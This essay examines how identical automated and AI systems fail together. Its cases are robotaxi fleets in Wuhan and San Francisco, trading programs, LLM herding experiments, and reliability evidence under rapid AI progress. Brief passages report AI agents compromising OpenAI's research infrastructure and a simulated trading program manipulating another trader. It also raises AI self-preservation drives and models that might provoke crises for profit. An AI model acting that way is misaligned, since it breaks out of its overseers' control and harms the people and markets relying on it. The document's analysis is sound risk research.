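Police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said there were at least 100, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours inside. Police said nobody was injured, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

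One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang that his car stopped on an elevated ring road. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about 30 minutes a recorded voice said the cause was a "network issue". Another passenger pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached a worker, who also blamed the network and said it was fine to get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

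The only official explanation is the police's preliminary finding of a "system failure". Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause by early September, according to FintecDaily. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news portal, states as fact that a lost cloud connection triggered the rule to stop on the spot, but names no source.

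If that account is right, the trigger was the failure of a shared service, as in the Amazon outage. The cars' software may have worked as designed, with the shared flaw in the specification, which required every car to stop in its lane when it lost the connection. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June, would require automated cars to use their own on-board systems to handle a loss of communications.

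The stoppage may have affected only part of the fleet. According to a machine-written summary attached to Caixin Global's report, Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan in late 2024, though many may have been off the road on the evening of the stoppage.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the day after the stoppage. China then stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally, but the freeze also prevented them from expanding. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China began granting permits again in July. Apollo Go cars returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August.

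### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

Dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in and around San Francisco's Presidio park after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them away. More than 30 blocked the only parking area for the show for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Mayor Lurie wrote to state officials that the cars had struggled even before the fireworks and had got stuck in traffic lanes, trapping shuttle buses behind them.

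Waymo blamed extreme congestion. The streets were crowded: Barmann (2026) points out in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that more people than expected had come to the show, many in their own cars. Uber, a competitor, instead blamed obstructions that Waymo's cars had caused. Both explanations could be partly true, because a car that stops in a jam makes the jam worse.

Lost connections may also have contributed, since many people in the area reported losing mobile service. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car with no connection cannot get remote help, and that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants to help cars that get stuck at the same time. Even a working connection might not be enough. Discussing the December 2025 blackout, when Waymo's cars also stalled, Stanford CIS speculated that the cars might have rejected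 everything the remote workers suggested.

There is no public evidence that a software defect caused the gridlock. Even without a defect, identical cars can block a road more thoroughly than a mix of drivers, because a situation that stops one car is likely to stop the next. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, described lines of Waymos in which the first car does not know what to do and "the rest turn into paperweights". At least two Waymos also drove over lit fireworks that night, and one caught fire. The cars may share a weakness in recognising fireworks, but two incidents are too few to tell.

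### Flaws in every car

Recall reports give much clearer evidence of shared software flaws. In the United States, a company must report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) even if it can correct the defect with a software update. Waymo filed three such reports between December 2025 and July 2026: NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo estimated in each that 100% of the recalled systems had the defect.

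| Flaw | Systems recalled | Events in the report | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars stopped for school buses, then moved off too early | 3,067 | 12 traffic citations, no collisions | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Cars might slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | One empty car, 20 April 2026 | Restrictions on driving in risky places and weather the same day |
| Cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Six in Phoenix in April 2026, seven near San Francisco on 18 May | Freeway restrictions, then a software update on 16–29 June |

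The school-bus flaw came from two features that interacted badly. Waymo's software had long included a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting behind a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road while the bus still had its stop sign out. The older feature had not caused this problem before the release.

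Every car had these flaws, but only a few failed at any one time, because each had to encounter a school bus, a flood or a construction zone before it could fail. Failures clustered where several cars encountered the same trigger. Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, as did all seven near San Francisco.

Central control of the fleet also made the response faster. Waymo restricted all 3,791 cars on the day one of them drove into floodwater. No authority could do that with 3,791 human drivers. But software corrections took longer. Waymo decided to release the school-bus correction on 30 October and installed it in stages, and its cars were still receiving citations on 14 November.

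### How similar trading rules deepen a fall

Traders often use a stop-loss, a rule to sell an asset if its price falls by a set amount. The rule limits one trader's losses, but the sale pushes the price down a little further for everyone else.

Suppose 100 funds hold the same share, and each fund's selling lowers the share's price by another 0.1% of its original value. If they all sell after a 5% fall, the fall grows to 15%. If they instead sell at different points, such as 5%, 5.2%, 5.4% and so on, the first fund's selling takes the fall to 5.1%, and the selling stops there because the next fund doesn't sell until 5.2%. German engineers used the same principle when they gave solar inverters different shutdown frequencies.

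Borrowing can force funds to sell even without such a rule. A fund with $1 million of its own money and $7 million of loans can hold $8 million of shares. If the shares fall by 5%, they are worth $7.6 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $0.6 million. To return to holding eight times its own money, the fund has to sell $2.8 million of shares, more than a third of its remaining holding. If other funds hold the same shares with similar loans, those sales can force them to sell too.

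*Agentic Trading*, a 2026 review of language models in finance, argues that agents trained on similar financial texts could produce similar trading signals and trigger their stop-losses at the same time. It presents this as a plausible mechanism, not as something observed in a real market.

### August 2007, May 2010 and August 2012

Simple trading programs have already failed in several ways. In the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares by statistical rules, suffered unusually large losses. The funds bought some shares and bet against others so that overall market movements would largely cancel out. They lost heavily on 7 and 8 August even though the market moved relatively little.

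In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of buying shares that had recently done badly and betting against those that had done well. It lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August, then gained 5.92% on 10 August. The standard deviation of its daily returns in 2006 was about 0.5%. Real funds with large loans would have lost several times as much. Khandani and Lo hypothesize that one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash, and that this hurt other funds with similar holdings and made them sell too. The quick rebound fits this explanation because it suggests that the selling, rather than bad news about the companies, had moved the prices. But they inferred this from public prices and had no access to the funds' records.

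The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began when one large investor started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion, according to a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The program started at 2:32 p.m., on a day when traders were already nervous. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price. As fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, the volume rose, so the program sold faster. The futures fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes up to 2:45:27.

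Many firms' automated systems then paused because prices had moved too far. Each pause was a sensible precaution, like a robotaxi's stop, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000. In 2015 US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash through deceptive orders, and he later pleaded guilty to related crimes.

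Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after an incomplete software update. According to the SEC's order, a technician installed new trading software on seven of the firm's eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused an instruction that had once activated a now-abandoned function, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened, that server kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

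Knight made the problem worse when its staff tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old function then started on those servers too, which raised the number of faulty servers from one to eight. Restoring an earlier version protects a group of copies only if that version is safe under current conditions.

If Khandani and Lo are right, the 2007 losses are the best example among these three events of the effects of shared strategies. Knight's loss resulted from one firm's error. The flash crash involved both one investor's large order and other firms' similar responses to it.

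### Do AI traders follow each other?

In a typical herding experiment, each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. Traders herd when they ignore their own hint and follow the others. In Hansen and Lee's 2025 Federal Reserve experiments, LLM agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). Hansen and Lee also found that the agents could be made to follow others when instructed to maximise profit in situations where following was the best choice.

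LLMs also seem less prone to bubbles than people. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, had LLMs trade an asset with a known value in a type of experiment where human traders regularly produce bubbles and crashes. The LLMs kept the price close to that value, whether the traders were all copies of one model or different models. But their strategies varied less than people's do. Traders with similar strategies will keep prices steady while those strategies work, but will probably all make mistakes at the same time if the strategies stop working.

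Other experiments found more herding. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes one in which similar instructions made agents trade alike, another in which markets of GPT agents had bubble-like swings, and a third in which models copied the analysts' ratings they had been given. A model that doesn't imitate other traders may still follow an analyst, and if all its copies follow the same analyst, they will trade alike without observing each other's trades.

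*Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) used the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose between two options and those who pick the less popular one win. This resembles a market where selling is profitable when most others are buying. Some of the 11 players in each game used one of the most capable, or frontier, models. The correlation between frontier players' choices was 0.22 to 0.25, compared with almost zero between the other players' choices.

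Frontier players would show roughly that correlation if each independently followed a shared cue with probability q = 0.74. If the cue favours each option equally often, the correlation is (2q − 1)², or about 0.23.

Even a weak correlation matters in a large market. If n players choose at random between buying and selling one share, and the correlation between their choices is ρ, the variance of the gap between buyers and sellers is

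n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 independent players, the typical gap (its standard deviation) is about 32 shares, but if ρ is 0.25, it is about 500. In the game itself, the market was slightly calmer with one frontier player than with none (variance per player fell from 1.00 to 0.89) and more volatile with six (1.60). But frontier players herded less when everyone used a frontier model, so the calculation for 1,000 players may overstate the gap in a market made up entirely of such models.

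Agreement can also help a market. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which LLM traders replaced noise traders, who trade without useful information. With all three model families tested, prices moved closer to the asset's true value as the share of LLM traders grew. The LLM traders had accurate information, so their agreement corrected wrong prices faster. If they had all received the same false information, their agreement could have pushed prices away from the true value just as efficiently.

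*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) links correlation more directly to crashes. It puts measured LLM decisions into a simulated market and finds how many agents it takes for their correlation to cause a crash. It also cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to slightly more than 1.4 independent judges.

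The experiments disagree on whether AI traders herd more or less than people, and they test different things. Some measure whether agents imitate others, and some measure whether agents act alike for any reason. The second kind is more relevant to a shared flaw, because copies with the same defect can all sell at once without imitating each other. None of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* applied standard herding measures to AI agents trading in live markets.

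### What financial regulators expect

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that if firms use the same AI models and data, their trading, lending and pricing could become more correlated and amplify market stress. It also listed firms' dependence on a few suppliers as a vulnerability. In October 2025 it found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked good data.

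The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee made a similar assessment in April 2025, warning that firms using similar models could take similar positions and then act alike during a crisis. It also raised the possibility that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, which would be deliberate behaviour rather than a malfunction. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a small-scale example in which one program learned to manipulate another trader through posts on a simulated social network, raising its own profit by about 50%.

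The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 argues that AI could improve risk management and make assets easier to trade, but could also make markets faster and more volatile under stress. The IMF looked at exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. Those that use AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed share funds took more than a year. Some of the AI funds traded even more during the turmoil of March 2020, which may be a sign of herding. However, there were few AI funds, and the AI they used was simpler than the agents of 2026.

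All three institutions treat a crash caused by AI herding as a possibility. This is reasonable, because the events of 2007 and 2010 show that the mechanism works with simpler programs, while experiments with LLMs have had mixed results.

### Stopping a market and stopping a fleet

Trading programs are more likely than cars to meet a trigger at the same moment, because a price change reaches every trader within a fraction of a second, while a flooded road affects only the cars that drive down it. But trades pass through exchanges, which can stop them in one place. At 2:45:28 p.m. on the day of the flash crash, the Chicago exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the index futures for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and soon began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled trades made at prices more than 60% away from their pre-crash levels.

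Cancelling trades doesn't always undo the damage. After Knight Capital's 2012 trading error, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 affected stocks, and Knight had to raise $400 million from investors within days to survive. A long crash can also ruin firms and cut off credit to people who never traded. But most of this damage takes hours or longer to develop, which gives regulators and central banks some time to respond.

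Vehicle collisions cannot be reversed, and they can happen too quickly for anyone to intervene. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in two seconds, which is less time than a remote worker would need to read a warning. If a flaw made 10,000 cars ignore stationary vehicles for two seconds, and one in a hundred of those cars was approaching a stationary vehicle, about 100 cars could crash. The operator could then order the whole fleet to stop, but the stopped cars might block ambulances.

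## What a fast takeoff changes

None of the failures described so far depended on rapid AI progress, but the hidden flaws took time to appear. CrowdStrike's software had its flaw for about five months before something triggered it, and Microsoft's servers had theirs for more than three months. During a takeoff lasting days to months, a developer might replace its model every week. Each version would then start work with almost no operating history and be replaced before a flaw of this kind appeared.

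### What a week without failures proves

If failures come at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). Statisticians usually set the upper limit on λ at the rate that makes this probability 5%. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/T, which they round to 3/T and call the rule of three. After T hours without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/T.

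Aviation regulators ask for less than about one failure in a billion hours where a fault could destroy an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements of this kind prompted their work on the limits of software testing. Showing such a rate takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single copy. A million copies would accumulate that in 3,000 hours (125 days). But if a new version replaces them after a week, they will have run for only 168 million hours, and the upper bound on their failure rate will be about 1.8 failures in 100 million hours, 18 times the required rate.

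Even this figure is too optimistic, because it treats the million copies as a million separate tests. That is reasonable for a fault in one substation's transformer, but not for a leap day or a bad update, which reaches every copy at once. For such a trigger, a week of operation gives 168 hours of evidence however many copies are running, so the bound is 3/168, or about 1.8% per hour.

| Time in use without a failure | Bound on separate failures (a million copies) | Bound on joint failures |
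|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.8 per 100 million copy-hours | one every 56 hours |
| 125 days | 1 per billion copy-hours | one every 42 days |
| 1 year | 0.34 per billion copy-hours | one every 4 months |
| 10 years | 0.034 per billion copy-hours | one every 3 years and 4 months |

These are upper bounds on the failure rate. Nobody would expect a model that has worked for a week to fail every 56 hours, but one week of operation is too little to rule that out. To show that joint failures happen less than once in ten years, an operator would have to run the same version for 30 years without a joint failure.

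Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that if you know nothing about a system except that it has worked for some period without failing, the chance that it will get through another period of the same length is only about one half. Operators normally have other information, such as earlier test results and knowledge of how the developers worked. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such sources helps, but not enough to demonstrate the very high reliability that some critical systems need. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, add that nobody can soundly demonstrate such reliability before the software is in operation. The evidence has to come from use, and weekly replacement keeps cutting that use short.

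### What carries over to the next version

A new version usually behaves like its predecessor in some respects, and the predecessor's record is still some evidence of how it will perform in those respects. But it is hard to know which respects those are, because a change in one part can create a flaw in another. For example, Waymo's new prediction software caused an older feature to make cars drive past stopped school buses.

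Suppose each new version has a 1% chance of adding a flaw that would make every copy fail, and that the event that triggers the flaw occurs at random about once a year. An operator who keeps one version for ten years has about a 1% chance of a joint failure in that time. If the failure happens, engineers repair the flaw, and that flaw does not return.

An operator who changes versions every week installs 520 of them in the same ten years. If each flaw disappears when its version is replaced, the trigger has only about a one-in-52 chance of arriving before that happens. The expected number of joint failures is 520 × 0.01 × 1/52, or 0.1, about ten times the risk of keeping one version. If each flaw instead carries over to later versions until it causes a failure, the expected number is nearly five.

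The two operators face similar risks in the first year if replacing a version removes its flaws. After that, the first operator's risk falls as its version keeps running without failure, while the second operator's risk stays the same. This comparison assumes that later versions are no better built than earlier ones. If later versions were much less likely to contain new flaws, frequent replacement could be safer.

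### Crews and warnings

A fallback crew has to be on duty and remember how to run the equipment. A fast takeoff would probably leave operators little time to forget. Dispatchers who ran a grid by hand in spring would still know how in autumn, whereas most of them would have retired after twenty years of gradual automation.

Attention and staffing can decline much sooner. Lermen (2026) points out in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that people who watch a competent automated process tend to stop double-checking after the first few rounds. Managers may also decide they need fewer people. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most capable agents. The question was hypothetical, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration*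 (2026) mentions a team that has stopped holding help sessions for researchers with faulty experiments, after attendance at several teams' sessions fell. A laboratory can easily restart such sessions, but a utility that had dismissed its night shift would need months or years to train another.

A fast takeoff also takes away the time to learn from small failures, which people already do slowly. The Virginia data centres that disconnected together in July 2024 gave grid operators a clear warning, but a larger group did the same two years later, before the rules meant to prevent it were ready. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout of April 2025 published its final report in 2026, at least eight months after the event. A developer that released a new version every week would release about 35 in eight months, so investigators might be explaining the faults of a model that nobody uses any more.

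Lermen has the same worry about the laboratories. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a very short time, researchers will have little time to study each system and apply what they learn to later ones.

Developers can deliberately slow down. In July 2026, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. A later episode suggests that such restraint may have a limited effect on the overall pace. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models in this kind of work fell by 59%, but other models used about 85% of the freed computing power.

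### Testing and repair also get faster

Better AI should also find and correct flaws faster, which could offset some of the lost time. Simulation is the most promising way to find them. A million simulated grids, each running at 100 times real speed, would complete 3 billion hours of operation in 30 hours. In theory, that is enough to show that joint failures happen less than once in a billion hours.

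The catch is that each simulated grid has to meet the same triggers as the real one, about as often. A simulator whose designers forgot about leap days will never reveal a leap-day flaw, however long it runs. Few forecasters in 2019 would have included a lockdown that emptied offices across a continent. Simulation can therefore replace waiting for the triggers that somebody has thought of, or that the simulator happens to generate, but not for the rest. (Proofs that a computer has checked need no waiting either, but they too cover only the properties that someone has written down.)

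Repair is already getting faster. OpenAI reports that its staff find coding agents excellent at troubleshooting research infrastructure. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic describes a case in which its Claude model diagnosed a broken data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Faster diagnosis would have shortened the Cloudflare and Amazon outages, which lasted hours, but it would not help a grid that has only a second or two before load shedding must begin.

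More output also means more to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a batch of AI-produced mathematical results. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Those corrections were arguably quick for mathematics, but a day is a long time to leave an error in a controller that is already running.

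Human reviewers cannot keep up by reading more. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. That is roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 people could read full-time. Most checking would have to be automatic, and Lermen expects automation to help most where success is easy to score. It should therefore help more with finding crashes, which are obvious when they happen, than with finding a wrong specification, because the score may contain the same mistake.

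### How fast AI is progressing

All of this depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. The Rundown AI gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without anyone stepping in. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices of task may explain part of the rise.

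Anthropic, using a different measure, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings used in the estimate.

A laboratory can complete many more tasks without progressing much faster, because the remaining work may hold it back. The most direct evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. It estimates that the company's scores on an index of many benchmarks have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

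According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods and falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder as the models improve.

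Doubled speed is not yet a fast takeoff. It brings two years' worth of earlier progress in one year, and a takeoff within months would require the speed itself to keep rising. Lermen offers a simple model in which the rate of improvement in AI research capability, C, is proportional to C:

dC/dt = kC

The solution is exponential growth, C₀e^(kt), with a constant doubling time. For comparison, Lermen combines two existing trends. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every 7 months, and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result about every 8 months. Since 1/7 + 1/8 is about 1/3.7, effective computing power doubles about every 3.7 months. At that rate, each hundredfold gain takes about two years.

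The result is very different if each doubling is quicker than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The first hundredfold gain then takes about 15 months, and the second only about 3.5. The main dispute about fast takeoff is whether anything like this will happen. As Lermen acknowledges, slow experiments, limited data, scarce hardware or diminishing returns to new ideas could prevent it.

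Forecasts range from a year to decades. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), interprets METR's findings similarly and stresses that METR observed no bottleneck. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Lermen, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028.

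Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the possibility seriously but see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

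That survey is old, and forecasts made since then have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. These results are a good reason to distrust the 2047 figure but a weaker reason to expect a takeoff within months, because progress can beat forecasts for years without becoming that abrupt.

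The pace is also partly a choice. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but listed drawbacks of one measure Pachocki suggested. Such limits would give each generation of models more time in use before the next replaced it.

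### Why adoption may be slower than progress

Even if AI takes off quickly inside the laboratories, it might spread to the power grid much more slowly. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor made the case in more detail in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute). They argue that in many fields where errors are dangerous, adoption trails invention by decades, and that safety is a major reason. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

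If this is right, a very fast takeoff makes part of the scenario less likely. A three-month takeoff would be over before most utilities had finished approving their first AI controller. Many who expect a fast takeoff would reply that a superintelligence could overcome such obstacles, a view that Kapoor and colleagues call technological determinism. Neither side can cite a precedent, but the obstacles already exist.

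However, the argument from slow adoption is much stronger for a first installation than for a replacement. California's grid operator reviews every proposed use of AI. But once a service runs on a supplier's model, the next version can arrive as a routine update, as Tesla's correction did for two million cars. Years of caution before the first installation would not help much if nobody repeated the review for each new version.

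Operators could also refuse to update. A utility with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep the same version for years, and every month without a failure adds to the evidence that this version is reliable, however quickly newer models appear. But refusing could become difficult, because newer versions would be more capable, suppliers would stop supporting the old ones, and attackers with more advanced AI might find ways to break them.

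### Which parts need a fast takeoff

Several parts of the scenario would fit a slow takeoff better. One model is more likely to spread through grids, vehicles and markets if its supplier has ten or twenty years to win customers and satisfy regulators. Human crews are also more likely to have forgotten how to take over by then. Joint failures can also happen without a takeoff, as the solar inverters and the CrowdStrike outage showed. A model that had worked well for a decade could still stop everywhere on the same day, because ten years without a joint failure cannot rule out an average rate of one every three or four years.

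Only a fast takeoff would cause each version to be replaced before it had built up a record, and leave too little time to act on the first small failure before a large one. Rapid progress could also leave customers with a single supplier, if one developer got so far ahead that its rivals' models were no longer worth buying.

The complete scenario therefore requires operators to hand control to one model, or at least build the connections that let it take control, before a takeoff makes its versions change too quickly to test. As of December 2026, no model is close to having that much control.

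## Whether a self-improving system would foresee the failure

A model that controlled grids, vehicles and markets would probably be much more capable than any model of 2026. If it was also improving itself, it would have to examine its own code and weights, and might find a shared flaw before the flaw did any harm.

Foreseeing the failure could mean knowing that identical copies tend to fail together, finding the particular flaw, or predicting when its trigger will come. Each is possible without the others. The clock in Microsoft's Zune went into an endless loop on 31 December 2008. The date was predictable, but Microsoft didn't know about the flaw. German engineers found the flaw in their solar inverters and knew which frequency would trigger it, but not when the grid would next reach that frequency. People had all three kinds of knowledge about the millennium bug, which would make many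 computers confuse 2000 with 1900 because programmers had stored years as two digits. They repaired most important systems in time.

A system could know the general danger and still not prevent the failure. CrowdStrike's engineers must have known that a bad update could disable many computers at once, yet they sent new rules to every customer at the same time. Predicting the trigger would help, but a system that finds the flaw can repair it without knowing when the trigger will come. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the system could find the flaw.

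### The case for foresight

A capable model will almost certainly know of the general danger, because engineers have written about common-cause failure for decades and developers train models on much of that writing.

The model may also have a reason to apply this knowledge to itself. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, because it cannot achieve the goal once it has stopped working. For example, a controller cannot keep a grid's frequency steady after it crashes. But the argument assumes a system that plans ahead for lasting goals, and a copy that handles one request and then stops running may have none. Even a system that plans ahead might have reasons to leave a flaw unfixed.

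A self-improving system would also have better tools for examining itself than a human engineer has for examining their own mind. It could copy itself, change one part of the copy, compare the two and discard the copy if the change went badly. Thousands of copies could search for flaws at once. They could also write mathematical proofs about their own code.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

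A test tries some inputs, while a proof covers every input that satisfies its assumptions. Even a small program that reads 300 on/off signals has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could test them all, but a proof can show that the program handles every one correctly.

To produce such a proof, an engineer or a model states a property in a formal language, for example that the program never reads past the end of a list, and then writes the proof. A checking program verifies each step. This used to take a lot of work. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

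AI is making proofs much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude first had to repair bugs it found in some of them, which is good evidence that a model can find hidden flaws in ordinary code. The program that checks the proofs is separate from Claude, so it would reject an invalid proof even if every copy of Claude made the same mistake.

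However, a proof covers only the property proved. One of Anthropic's results shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A single-threaded program does one thing at a time, so a similar proof would not cover Amazon's outage, in which copies of a program interfered with each other. The size limit could matter too, since Cloudflare's software failed on a list longer than anyone had planned for. A program with no memory errors can also still send a power station the wrong command.

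A memory-safety proof might have caught CrowdStrike's flaw, but only if it had been based on the correct number of values that Falcon received. A proof based on the company's faulty definition would have missed the flaw, just as the company's validation program did.

Proofs about a model's weights are much harder than proofs about code. Researchers can prove narrow properties of small neural networks, such as that a tiny change to an input will not alter the output. But nobody has formally defined a sensible response to a heatwave, so nobody can prove that a model running a power grid would respond sensibly to one.

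### Why the system might miss the flaw

Turchin and Denkenberger expect self-improvement to create bugs as well as remove them. Each new version of the code may contain new bugs, so a system that rewrites itself more often is likely to create more of them. Its first programmers may also have left "sleeping" bugs that appear only at a very late stage. As the system becomes more complex, its number of internal states grows so fast that testing becomes difficult and eventually intractable. They suggest this could limit the growth of most self-improving AIs or push them into riskier changes, especially if they have rivals.

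The growing number of states is a better argument against testing than against proofs. Engineers can keep a large program manageable by dividing it into parts with few connections, although a model's weights are harder to divide this way. Alan Turing proved that no single method can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually finish. Engineers can still prove that many particular programs will finish or will keep running, so Turchin and Denkenberger go too far when they cite the halting problem to conclude that nobody, including the AI itself, can predict whether the AI will halt.

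Dormant bugs are a more serious problem, because the system that looks for them may have inherited them. This might not matter if the bug is a bad line of code, which a model can read like any other. But if the model learned in training that every year has 365 days, the tests it writes will leave out the leap day.

A separate checker built from the same base model would probably leave out the same day. A checker from another company might do better, but its errors would still overlap with the first model's. The most useful checker would get its list of days from somewhere else, such as an astronomical calendar.

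The "safe mode" that Turchin and Denkenberger hope for would avoid part of this problem because nobody has to find the flaw first. A system that knows only the general danger could arrange for a simple controller to take over whenever a power grid's frequency leaves its normal range, whatever the cause. The system would still have to choose a warning sign that the unknown flaw would produce.

### Trusting a successor

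A self-improving system also has to judge successors whose decisions it cannot fully predict, because it would have little need for a successor whose every decision it could work out in advance. It therefore has to approve the successor on general grounds, much as someone can expect a chess champion to win without being able to predict the moves.

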